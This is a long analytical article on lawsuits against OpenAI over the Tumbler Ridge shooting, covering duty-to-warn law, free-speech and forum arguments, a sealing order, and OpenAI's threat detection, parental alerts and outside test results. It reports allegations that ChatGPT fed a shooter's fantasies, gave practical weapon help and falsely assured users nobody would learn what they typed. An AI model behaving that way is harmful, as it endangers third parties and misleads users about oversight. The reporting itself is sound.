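While Canadian regulators were trying to get documents from OpenAI, families and survivors from Tumbler Ridge were suing the company in California. The province joined them in September 2026. They argue that OpenAI had a duty to warn, which is a legal obligation to alert the police or a possible victim to a danger another person poses. Altman's apology doesn't settle whether OpenAI had that duty, because the law often doesn't require a warning even when nearly everyone thinks one should have been given.

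### Why there is usually no duty to warn

In the United States, someone who overhears a stranger planning a murder and tells nobody has usually done nothing illegal, even if a phone call would have saved the victim. Judges have been reluctant to make people help strangers, and they would have trouble choosing which of several silent bystanders should pay damages.

This rule protects bystanders, but anyone whose own conduct creates a danger owes reasonable care to the people it foreseeably threatens. Casebriefs' *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, a summary for law students, explains that a bystander may also have to control a dangerous person, or warn about them, if the bystander has a "special relationship" with that person or the potential victim, such as a jailer's relationship with a prisoner.

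In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California applied this exception to psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the therapist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

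Her parents sued, and the court allowed their case against the therapists and the university to proceed. It held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Confidentiality does not remove this duty when disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger, according to PastPaperHero's *Tarasoff v. Regents of Univ. of Cal*. In 1985 California's legislature narrowed therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

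### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Families sued OpenAI on April 29, 2026, accusing it of negligence for not reporting the shooter after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Thirty more people sued in early September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Premier David Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province and the local school district also sued.

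OpenAI twice asked a court to dismiss the suits, though news reports of these requests appeared in September, November and December. In September it argued that the cases belonged in Canada. On November 18 it argued that they should fail wherever a court heard them, as IT之家 reported. A version of the second request without most of the redactions became public on December 7. Bot Mutiny gave that date for the request itself, which makes it look like a response to the judge's December 3 order on the chat logs, but OpenAI had filed it weeks before the order.

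| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 29 | Families sue OpenAI for negligence |
| September 2 | Thirty more people sue; the legal news service MLex reports OpenAI's request to move the litigation to Canada |
| September 18 | Canadian media report that OpenAI has filed dozens of such requests |
| September 21 | British Columbia sues in federal court in California |
| October 29 | Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI's duty with a therapist's |
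| November 5 | Plaintiffs answer the request to move the cases |
| November 18 | OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss all 41 suits because it had no duty to warn and the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations |
| December 3 | The judge refuses to seal the quoted conversations |
| December 7 | The public can read most of OpenAI's November 18 request |
| December 8 | The release date the judge set for the amended complaints |

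*B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026) gives the date of the province's suit. As of December 8, no ruling on either of OpenAI's requests was public.

When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' version of the facts is true and asks whether the law would then give them a claim. OpenAI's totals of refusals and referrals to help therefore matter little at this stage. Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn is a question of law, so Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley could most easily end the claims about OpenAI not calling the police by ruling that it had no such duty. If she applies California law, she will have to predict how the state's highest court would rule on a kind of company it has never considered.

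### From a therapist to a chatbot company

To establish a special relationship, Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Jesse Van Rootselaar, and that OpenAI therefore had a responsibility similar to a therapist's to act on its reviewers' warnings (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI replied that neither it, nor Altman, nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

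A company's lack of a therapist's license doesn't settle whether it has a duty to warn. In 1976 the court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, which it compared with other relationships, such as a doctor's with an infectious patient. A license matters under the 1985 statute, but the statute only limits therapists' duty. It doesn't rule out a duty to warn for others, and a company that isn't a therapist can't claim its protection.

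A better argument for OpenAI is that running a service with hundreds of millions of users differs from treating a patient. A therapist agrees to take on a patient, gets to know them over time and is trained to judge risk. A therapist who hears a threat can also act on it. Van Rootselaar confided in ChatGPT, which could not call anyone, and OpenAI's staff knew nothing about her until the software flagged her account. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI built the program, stored her messages and chose who would review them, so it should not benefit from dividing the therapist's role between a program and its staff.

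The Tarasoff ruling on the campus police is an awkward precedent for the plaintiffs. The police had Poddar in custody, judged his state of mind and released him, yet the court found that they had no special relationship and therefore no duty to warn. OpenAI's reviewers, who read the flagged conversations, judged the danger and closed the account, look more like those officers than like the therapist. But the officers had a single short encounter, while OpenAI had a longer written record and a continuing customer.

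California's courts have recognized new special relationships since then. In 2018 the state's highest court held that universities must protect their students from foreseeable violence in classrooms and other curricular settings. But a university has a relationship with the students it must protect. The children and staff at Tumbler Ridge had no comparable tie to OpenAI, so the plaintiffs have to rely on the company's relationship with the shooter.

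The plaintiffs have a stronger case on foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable company would have seen the danger coming. According to McIntyre, they claim that two OpenAI reviewers judged the danger real and serious and advised the company to alert Canadian authorities. This claim is narrower than the reported debate among a dozen employees, and easier to prove, because lawyers can question the two reviewers under oath. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its referral threshold. But the company set that threshold itself, and a jury could find that a reasonable company would have set a lower one.

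O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account could also matter at trial. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria over several months. If it did so before February 10, 2026, the rule might not cover the change. That timing would show that the public outcry did not start the change, and it could help the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI had already seen the weakness in its old test.

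The need for an identifiable victim is a more serious obstacle. In 1980 California's highest court rejected a claim against a county that had released a violent teenager who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood if released, and who then did. The court reasoned that he had threatened no particular child, and that officials could hardly warn every family. Van Rootselaar's published messages mention a mall in Alberta and a high-rise in Calgary. The complaints also say she played out school attacks, but a general fantasy about a school might still be too vague under that ruling.

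The plaintiffs could reply that the ruling makes less sense when the proper warning is a call to the police. Officials in 1980 would have had to alert a whole neighborhood, whereas OpenAI needed to make only one call, and officers could have looked for possible targets themselves. This is a persuasive policy argument, but accepting it would remove much of the limit that keeps the duty manageable, because a company could then have a duty to warn about almost any user who wrote about violence.

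A stalking case in California fits the old rule better. The plaintiff, Jane Doe, says OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She alleges that the company knew he was dangerous but did not warn anyone he had named in his chat logs. If that is right, OpenAI had the names of possible victims, but it might still have struggled to find or contact them.

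Finally, the plaintiffs have to prove causation by showing that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented the killings eight months later. Van Rootselaar's choice to shoot doesn't by itself clear OpenAI of liability, since a duty to warn is meant to prevent violence by a dangerous person. OpenAI can point out that the police already knew about her mental health and had once removed guns from the house. The families can answer that a description of gun violence would have given officers a new reason to keep guns out of the house. Causation may be the hardest part of the case to decide without testimony from the officers.

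### Whether reviewing an account creates a duty

The plaintiffs could also make an argument that doesn't depend on comparing OpenAI with a therapist. American law sometimes holds people liable for carelessly carrying out a protective task they took on voluntarily, usually only if the attempt increased the danger or someone relied on it. For example, a company that agrees to inspect a building's elevators can be liable to passengers if it does the work badly and the owner, relying on that inspection, doesn't hire anyone else.

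OpenAI did take on the task of looking for violent users, but the rest of the theory fits Tumbler Ridge poorly. Nobody in the town is known to have relied on OpenAI's reviewers, and in June 2025 the company had not yet explained its police referrals in any detail. The review also did not clearly increase the danger. After the ban, OpenAI could no longer monitor Van Rootselaar's activity on the first account, but without the review, the police would have known just as little and Van Rootselaar could have kept using the account.

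The theory may become stronger in future cases. A parent who links an account to a teenager's may watch less closely because OpenAI has promised to send an alert when reviewers see acute distress. If the reviewers carelessly miss the danger, the parent can argue that the family relied on the promise. A company would then face more liability than if it had offered no safety feature.

The same problem affects any duty that begins only when staff learn of a danger, as it would affect a prosecution based on what reviewers knew. Even a company that screened conversations might discourage staff from writing down their worries, because a message recommending a call to the police would become evidence against the company if nobody called.

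The justices in the Tarasoff case disagreed about a version of this problem. Four of the seven joined the main opinion, which applies the duty to therapists who should have recognized the danger as well as those who did. Stanley Mosk, who wrote separately, would have imposed it only on therapists who had actually predicted violence, because he doubted that anyone could predict it reliably. Mosk's rule would give chatbot companies a reason not to look for signs of violence. The main opinion's rule would push them to monitor every conversation for dangers they "should" have recognized, which would alarm the people who already object to OpenAI's reading private chats.

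Liability could also make companies report too much. If a company could owe millions of dollars for failing to report a dangerous user but nothing for reporting a harmless one, its lawyers will tell it to report. A mistaken report harms the user, who has to face police at the door. OpenAI already refers users to the police, though no court has decided that it has a duty to do so, and a ruling against it could sharply increase the number of referrals.

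Corley could reduce the problem with a narrow ruling, for example by limiting the duty to cases in which trained reviewers had concluded that a user posed a serious danger. That would leave out most flagged accounts but might cover Van Rootselaar's, if two reviewers did reach that conclusion. It would still favor companies without reviewers. A legislature could fix this by requiring companies to screen for threats and protecting them when they report in good faith. A judge could not easily do both in one lawsuit.

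Under current law, OpenAI has the better argument about a special relationship, mainly because of the campus police and the requirement for an identifiable victim. The suits could still succeed, because the plaintiffs also complain about what ChatGPT said.

### ChatGPT's answers and the First Amendment

Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. They say ChatGPT fed her fantasies and gave her practical help. Such a claim doesn't require a special relationship, because it concerns a danger that the company's own product allegedly created. But aiding and abetting normally requires knowledge of the wrongdoing, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have seen the most damaging answers before the attack.

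OpenAI's free-speech defense mainly addresses claims about ChatGPT's answers. According to McIntyre, the company argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The US Supreme Court gave video games that protection in 2011, when it struck down a California law against selling violent ones to minors. ChatGPT has no rights of its own, so the defense has to depend on the right to publish that OpenAI can claim and on its users' rights to speak and to receive information.

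The users' right is a serious reason for caution. A historian can learn from ChatGPT about past massacres, and a novelist can get help with a murder scene. If OpenAI could owe damages whenever a user later killed someone, it would have reason to refuse both. Publishers would face the same risk whenever a reader of their books killed someone.

The comparison to books is weaker for the exchanges that matter most in these cases. An author writes the same text for every reader without knowing what any of them intends, while ChatGPT composes an answer for one user, sometimes after that user has described a wish to kill people. Free speech also doesn't protect every kind of instruction. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But unlike OpenAI, that publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help murderers.

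Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined at that early stage to hold that they are, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

The defense helps OpenAI much less against the claim that it should have called the police. A call would not have stopped ChatGPT from answering or users from reading its answers. OpenAI could argue that people will ask fewer questions if they fear a police visit, but it already makes such calls voluntarily.

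A widow is suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, and the company has raised free speech and the lack of a duty to warn as defenses. She replied that the First Amendment could not shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Her claim that OpenAI should have warned someone is weaker than the one from Tumbler Ridge. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's staff had read Phoenix Ikner's messages, and the most alarming ones came within three hours of the attack. Florida's courts have also been less receptive to such claims. In a 1991 case against a psychiatrist, a state appeals court refused to follow the California ruling, though the legislature has since written its own reporting rules for therapists. Her claim about ChatGPT's answers is easier to argue, because it explained a gun's safety catch to Ikner after he had asked about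 a shooting at his university.

Jane Doe's suit shows how plaintiffs can sue OpenAI without arguing that it had to call anyone. In her complaint, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to put engagement ahead of safety and removed safeguards that would have made it reject false premises. She argues that this created a foreseeable risk of encouraging harmful conduct "directed at identifiable individuals". She also alleges failure to warn, but under product law this usually means that a manufacturer failed to tell people about its product's dangers. A company could lose a defective-design case even if it never read users' conversations, so not reading them wouldn't protect it from this kind of claim.

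### California or British Columbia

OpenAI has asked a US court in California to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. A US court can decline a case if a foreign court is a much better place to hear it. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI says British Columbia's interest in these questions "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies with headquarters there.

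OpenAI also has a practical argument for hearing the lawsuits in Canada. Much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, where a California court can't force witnesses to testify, as MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports. To show that a call would have changed nothing, OpenAI will need testimony from the officers who visited the house and the people who treated Van Rootselaar.

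The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who took part in reviewing her account was in California. Each side is right about where its own witnesses are. A Canadian court would be closer to the evidence on whether a warning would have worked, while a California court would be closer to the evidence on why OpenAI didn't give one. The California evidence seems more important because the lawsuits are about OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI's strongest factual defense may depend on the Canadian evidence.

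British Columbia's government knows the province's interests and still chose to sue in a San Francisco court, which also weakens OpenAI's appeal to those interests.

Money may explain part of the dispute over where the lawsuits should be heard. The plaintiffs say that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. American judges usually give little weight to the prospect of a smaller award in a foreign court, unless the remedy there is so poor that it amounts to none. Families who could recover only funeral costs have a better case for that exception than most plaintiffs, though courts have often accepted modest damages as adequate.

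### Judge Corley's order of December 3

The first important ruling in the litigation was about access to the chat logs. The plaintiffs had quoted Van Rootselaar's conversations in their amended complaints and briefs against moving the cases to Canada. OpenAI and Altman wanted the quotations sealed. Corley ruled more than a month after the dispute came before her.

American court papers are normally public. Anyone who wants to seal a document as important as a complaint has to give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in reading it. Corley found that none of the three grounds OpenAI and Altman gave met this standard, The Canadian Press reported.

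They cited the continuing police investigation of the shooting, but the Royal Canadian Mounted Police hadn't asked the court to keep anything secret, and the provincial government, a plaintiff, opposed sealing. It would have been odd for Corley to protect the investigation from a risk the investigators hadn't raised.

The second ground was British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference" to rules about how online platforms use a person's information. No person or public body in the province had claimed a privacy interest in the material while the request was pending. Van Rootselaar was dead, so the company was the only obvious party left to defend her privacy.

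OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that the company could not consent to disclosure. She added that a blanket seal was "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already described many of the conversations.

The order keeps hidden specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, which the plaintiffs had themselves asked to redact, and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. Bot Mutiny reports that the court identified only one such name in the complaint from the province and the school district.

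Corley also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

The full chat logs, an exhibit to the province's complaint, are still sealed. Corley gave the two sides seven days to discuss what should stay secret and 14 days, until December 17, to file a request. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, had asked to join the case and unseal the records, but she denied this because her ruling had made it unnecessary. If most of the exhibit becomes public, readers will be able to check OpenAI's claim that the plaintiffs quote selectively and its count of refusals.

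### The open question about stored messages

Corley ruled only that OpenAI, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the Stored Communications Act required it to keep ChatGPT conversations secret. Another company, or OpenAI with a fuller argument, could still persuade a court that the Act covers chatbots.

Congress passed the Act in 1986 for services that carry or store people's messages. An email usually passes between two customers, and the company carrying it may not reveal the contents unless one of them consents or another exception applies. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot because no other person receives the message. If OpenAI counts as the recipient of what a user types to ChatGPT, it may be able to consent to disclosure on its own, and the Act would do little to stop it from sharing conversations. If it counts only as a service that stores the user's messages, the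 user's consent would matter much more.

Whether the Act covers ChatGPT also affects the duty to warn. The Act's emergency exception lets companies voluntarily share messages with the authorities if they believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A threat to attack a school tomorrow easily meets that standard, but a teenager's undated fantasies about shooting people may not. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that a court should not punish it for withholding conversations that federal law stopped it from sharing. It would then also have to explain how its looser referral criteria, which don't require a date, stay within the exception.

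In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, concludes from the order that people can't claim the same privacy interest in what they type to a chatbot, and that the company can disclose it at its sole discretion. Earlier cases had already shown that courts can use these records as evidence, as she warns, but her claim about sole discretion goes further than Corley did. Even if the Act turns out not to apply, OpenAI has promised to require a warrant before giving US police a user's conversations, and the Fourth Amendment may limit what police can demand. Neither the promise nor the amendment would necessarily stop the company from volunteering a conversation to the police, which the plaintiffs say it should have done in June 2025.

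## How ChatGPT detects danger and whom it alerts

OpenAI already looks for dangerous users, whatever the courts decide about a duty to warn. On April 28, 2026, the day before families from Tumbler Ridge sued it in California, the company gave its fullest description of how it finds them. Over the next six months, it added notes that keep track of warning signs across conversations, alerts to people other than the police, and new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss.

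### One conversation from flag to outcome

Theo, an invented user, is 17 and has linked his account to his father's. One evening he tells ChatGPT that two boys at school have humiliated him and that he lies awake imagining them hurt. The next evening he returns to the same conversation, asks when schools usually unlock their side doors, and writes that both boys will be sorry on Friday.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for tactics or planning, so it might decline to discuss the doors. Separate software also checks what Theo types. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem in steps), hash-matching and blocklists. Hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known banned files, would not help much because Theo has uploaded nothing. Nor would a blocklist of forbidden items, such as particular terms, because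 he uses ordinary words. A classifier might score his remark about Friday high enough to flag it. A reasoning model has a better chance of connecting the side doors with the two boys. OpenAI has not published the scores that trigger a flag or explained how it combines the tools.

If the software flags the conversation, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and the text around them, and looks for patterns in Theo's behavior over time. If Theo had begun by asking for help with a school play and the two boys were characters in it, the reviewer could dismiss the flag. Otherwise the reviewer has to decide whether Theo broke OpenAI's rules, which cover threats and intimidation, and whether he might really attack someone.

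OpenAI investigates more deeply the small share of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Its staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", presumably a fixed set of questions, and experts in mental health and behavior help with difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police. Theo has identified his targets and hinted at a day but hasn't mentioned a weapon. Under the stricter test OpenAI used in June 2025, the lack of a weapon might have ruled out a referral, but it no longer necessarily does.

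The table shows how Theo's case could end.

| What reviewers conclude | What OpenAI does | Who else finds out |
|---|---|---|
| He is writing a play | Dismisses the flag | Nobody |
| He is threatening the boys, but an attack seems unlikely | Bans him | His father |
| He may soon attack them | Bans him and tells the police | The police and his father |
| He is in acute distress and may hurt himself | Alerts his father | His father |

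If Theo were an adult, OpenAI would not tell his father about the ban. It tells only the user about most bans for violence. Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI can restore an account it banned by mistake, but it can't undo a police visit.

Human reviewers can correct a mistaken flag, but they never see conversations the software misses. OpenAI has not published how many conversations reach each stage or how many flags its reviewers dismiss. These figures would give outsiders a first estimate of false positives. OpenAI could include them in its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

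### Safety summaries

Theo's question about side doors is alarming only when read with what he wrote the evening before. If he had asked it in a new conversation, ChatGPT might have answered him as it would a boy who is often late for school. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) introduced safety summaries to address this problem.

A safety summary is a short, factual note about something worrying in an earlier conversation. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the note, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. A note about Theo might record that he had imagined two classmates being hurt. ChatGPT could then refuse to discuss the doors or try to calm him down. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, but it did not say how long or describe any way for users to read and correct them.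 Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

The notes affect ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI did not describe using them to flag accounts for its reviewers. They are therefore a better response to the Florida State University case, in which ChatGPT missed a pattern in one user's questions, than to Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had read the messages.

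The same update trained ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up within one long conversation, the weakness OpenAI had admitted on the day Adam Raine's parents sued. OpenAI tested both changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
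| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails. It is also unclear whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT had given the safe response in 40 of 100 tests, a 50% improvement could mean 60 safe responses in relative terms or 90 in percentage points. The figure for harm to others may be low because ChatGPT already responded safely in most of those tests, but a relative improvement of about 16% could be a rise from 80% to 93% or from 50% to 58%.

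A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if ChatGPT's rate on the long self-harm tests rose by half, it started at 67% or lower, and if it rose by 50 percentage points, it started at 50% or lower. Either way, ChatGPT failed at least a third of those tests before the update. OpenAI had picked difficult cases, so ChatGPT probably failed real users less often than that.

There is also little evidence about false positives. OpenAI compared ordinary conversations with and without the notes and found no meaningful difference in which answers users preferred. That is reassuring for most people, but a crime novelist's research could still end up in a note and lead ChatGPT to give guarded answers about a murder scene. Measuring that risk would require testing harmless conversations that look dangerous, and OpenAI reported no results for those.

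In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI did not explain who or what gave the scores. The lower score for accuracy matters more, because ChatGPT may carry a mistake in a note into later conversations. The 4.34 average could come from small errors in many notes or serious errors in a few.

### Trusted Contact

In August 2025 OpenAI was considering letting users name someone ChatGPT could contact in a crisis. It began releasing the feature on May 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works like this:

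1. An adult user chooses one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
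4. A small team of specially trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short alert by email, text message or app notification.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. Trusted Contact is easier to defend than a police referral because the user has agreed in advance that a particular person may find out. The warning in the third step gives the user another chance to object. A user who regrets the choice could presumably remove the contact before the reviewers finish, which respects the user's wishes but could also defeat the purpose of the feature.

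According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human reviewers only if ChatGPT has told the user that their trusted contact may be alerted. This rule seems to apply only to the trusted contacts feature, because OpenAI describes no such warning for people whose violent messages its staff read. Police might lose the chance to stop an attack if ChatGPT warned the attacker first.

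The alert contains the user's name, a statement that suicide came up in a worrying way, and a request to check in, but no quotations or transcript. In OpenAI's sample, the only indication of when the conversation happened is the word "recently". The contact can't tell whether the user wrote the messages ten minutes ago or the previous night, or whether they described a plan or a passing thought. More detail would help the contact judge the danger, but fewer people might sign up if a relative or friend could read what they had typed.

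To try to make up for the missing detail, OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* recommends asking the person directly about suicide, since research shows that the question doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. It also tells contacts to call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. The one-hour target covers only OpenAI's review, so the contact may see the alert much later. The company warns users not to rely on the feature alone.

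The help page is also narrower than OpenAI's May announcement, because it mentions only suicide, while the announcement referred to self-harm. Someone who cuts themselves without wanting to die seems to fit only the announcement's wording. OpenAI may have changed the rule or just chosen a clearer word.

Trusted Contact can only help users who have someone to name and think to do so before a crisis, and many of the loneliest users will have nobody. In its April description, OpenAI mentioned calling the police only about danger to others, so a suicidal adult without a contact will probably get a hotline number and encouragement to call it.

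### Alerts to parents and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI began alerting parents in September 2025, at first only about self-harm. It widened the alerts in July 2026. Constantin reports that if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence, it now also tells the parent who has linked to that account.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, Jesse Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI closed her first account. Under the July change, her mother would have learned of the ban if the two had linked their accounts. Her mother would have known things OpenAI's reviewers probably didn't, such as whether there were guns in the house. Whether alerting her would have prevented the attack is uncertain, as it is for alerting the police.

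On August 18 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger default protections on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. The teen version isn't supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also adds parental alerts about eating disorders, but parents still can't read the conversations.

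Teenagers get this version automatically if they give an age under 18 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are minors, based on things such as what they discuss and when they use ChatGPT. But alerts work only if the family has linked accounts, and a teenager can break the link at any time. Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses technology for families, was skeptical from the start. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, argued that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

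### What outside testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on October 7, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute tested the chatbot with more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half of them before the teen version came out. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so the rating was unfavorable to one of its funders.

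The most worrying result was that none of the test conversations triggered an alert to a parent. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and played four invented teenagers in crisis. One of the teenagers, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, asked ChatGPT for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

OpenAI objected that most of this testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. It told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not, but it did not publish how many. The delay therefore weakens the result but doesn't explain why the accounts linked for longer also produced no alerts. It also means that parents who link accounts after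 a frightening evening get no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI mentioned the delay on a help page only after the institute's tests.

Testers did receive four alerts in a separate set of tests that lasted for weeks. Two came before the launch of the teen version, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. The institute inferred from this pattern that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

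Four alerts are weak evidence for that conclusion. They also came from paid accounts, while the accounts that produced no alerts were free, so length of use wasn't the only difference. The tests also can't show whether the software missed the conversations or reviewers read them and decided against an alert. A reviewer might have guessed that a new account with such a dramatic story belonged to a tester. OpenAI could find out by checking internally what happened to the accounts.

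The institute also compared how ChatGPT answered the same mental health prompts before and after the launch. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided that 201 of the prompts called for a hotline, a particular kind of professional or other medical help. ChatGPT offered at least one of these in 77% of its answers to those prompts before the launch and 74% after. The difference, about six prompts, is too small to show that the teen version made the answers worse, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime.

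The share of those answers that mentioned a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. ChatGPT recommended talking to a trusted adult in 94% of answers, up from 87%. But for some teenagers, including the one with the abusive father, a parent may be the wrong adult to talk to. The institute wants products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, because a single miss can be fatal.

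OpenAI replied that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both sides could be right, because the total would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT when school started, or if it showed hotlines to people who didn't need them. The institute found some sign of the latter when ChatGPT offered crisis help in answer to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the experts thought none of them called for it.

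Testers also opened several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote like much younger users. Over seven days, they mentioned middle school and locker combinations and told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. ChatGPT repeated their age back but never moved them into the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its estimate can take up to two weeks, that users get some extra protection in the meantime, and that it deliberately looks for several signs of age. OpenAI has a fair point about timing, since the test ended after one week. But in August it had promised to move users automatically if they "state their age is between 13 and 17", and few parents would guess that this doesn't include a child telling ChatGPT their age.

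The institute found that on a linked account for a 16-year-old, ChatGPT said it would not contact the parents, although parental alerts were on. The Tumbler Ridge complaints similarly allege that ChatGPT assured Van Rootselaar that no one would know what she told it. Such assurances are probably easier to fix than detection. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to explain that staff may read a conversation and that someone else may be told about it.

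### The October limits on violence

On October 30 OpenAI announced that within weeks it would begin rolling out new limits on how much detail ChatGPT gives any user about past massacres and their perpetrators. ChatGPT won't reconstruct an attack, explain which weapons the killer used and how he got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Constantin reports that the limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, but people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs.

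These rules cover subjects close to some of what Phoenix Ikner asked about before the Florida State University shooting. They are in tension with OpenAI's defense that anyone could have found the same facts online, because ChatGPT will now withhold details of past attacks even when they are available elsewhere. That doesn't make OpenAI liable for its earlier answers, but it suggests the company no longer thinks public availability is a good enough reason to provide such details. The limits will take a convenient source away from historians and journalists, but they may also give a few potential killers less encouragement.

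Teenagers will no longer get practical answers from ChatGPT about weapons or how security systems work, Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The rule covers even a question that "appears harmless". If OpenAI treats door locks as security, ChatGPT could refuse Theo's question about the doors under a rule like this without knowing anything about the two boys. The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on detecting a threat. However, it also affects the many teenagers who hunt or shoot for sport, some of whom will be asking how to handle a gun safely.

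ChatGPT will give adults more cautious answers about information that could be misused if their recent chats show warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny. It will also be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such conversations, OpenAI may pause the account (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026)). The company is working on alerts for parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason.

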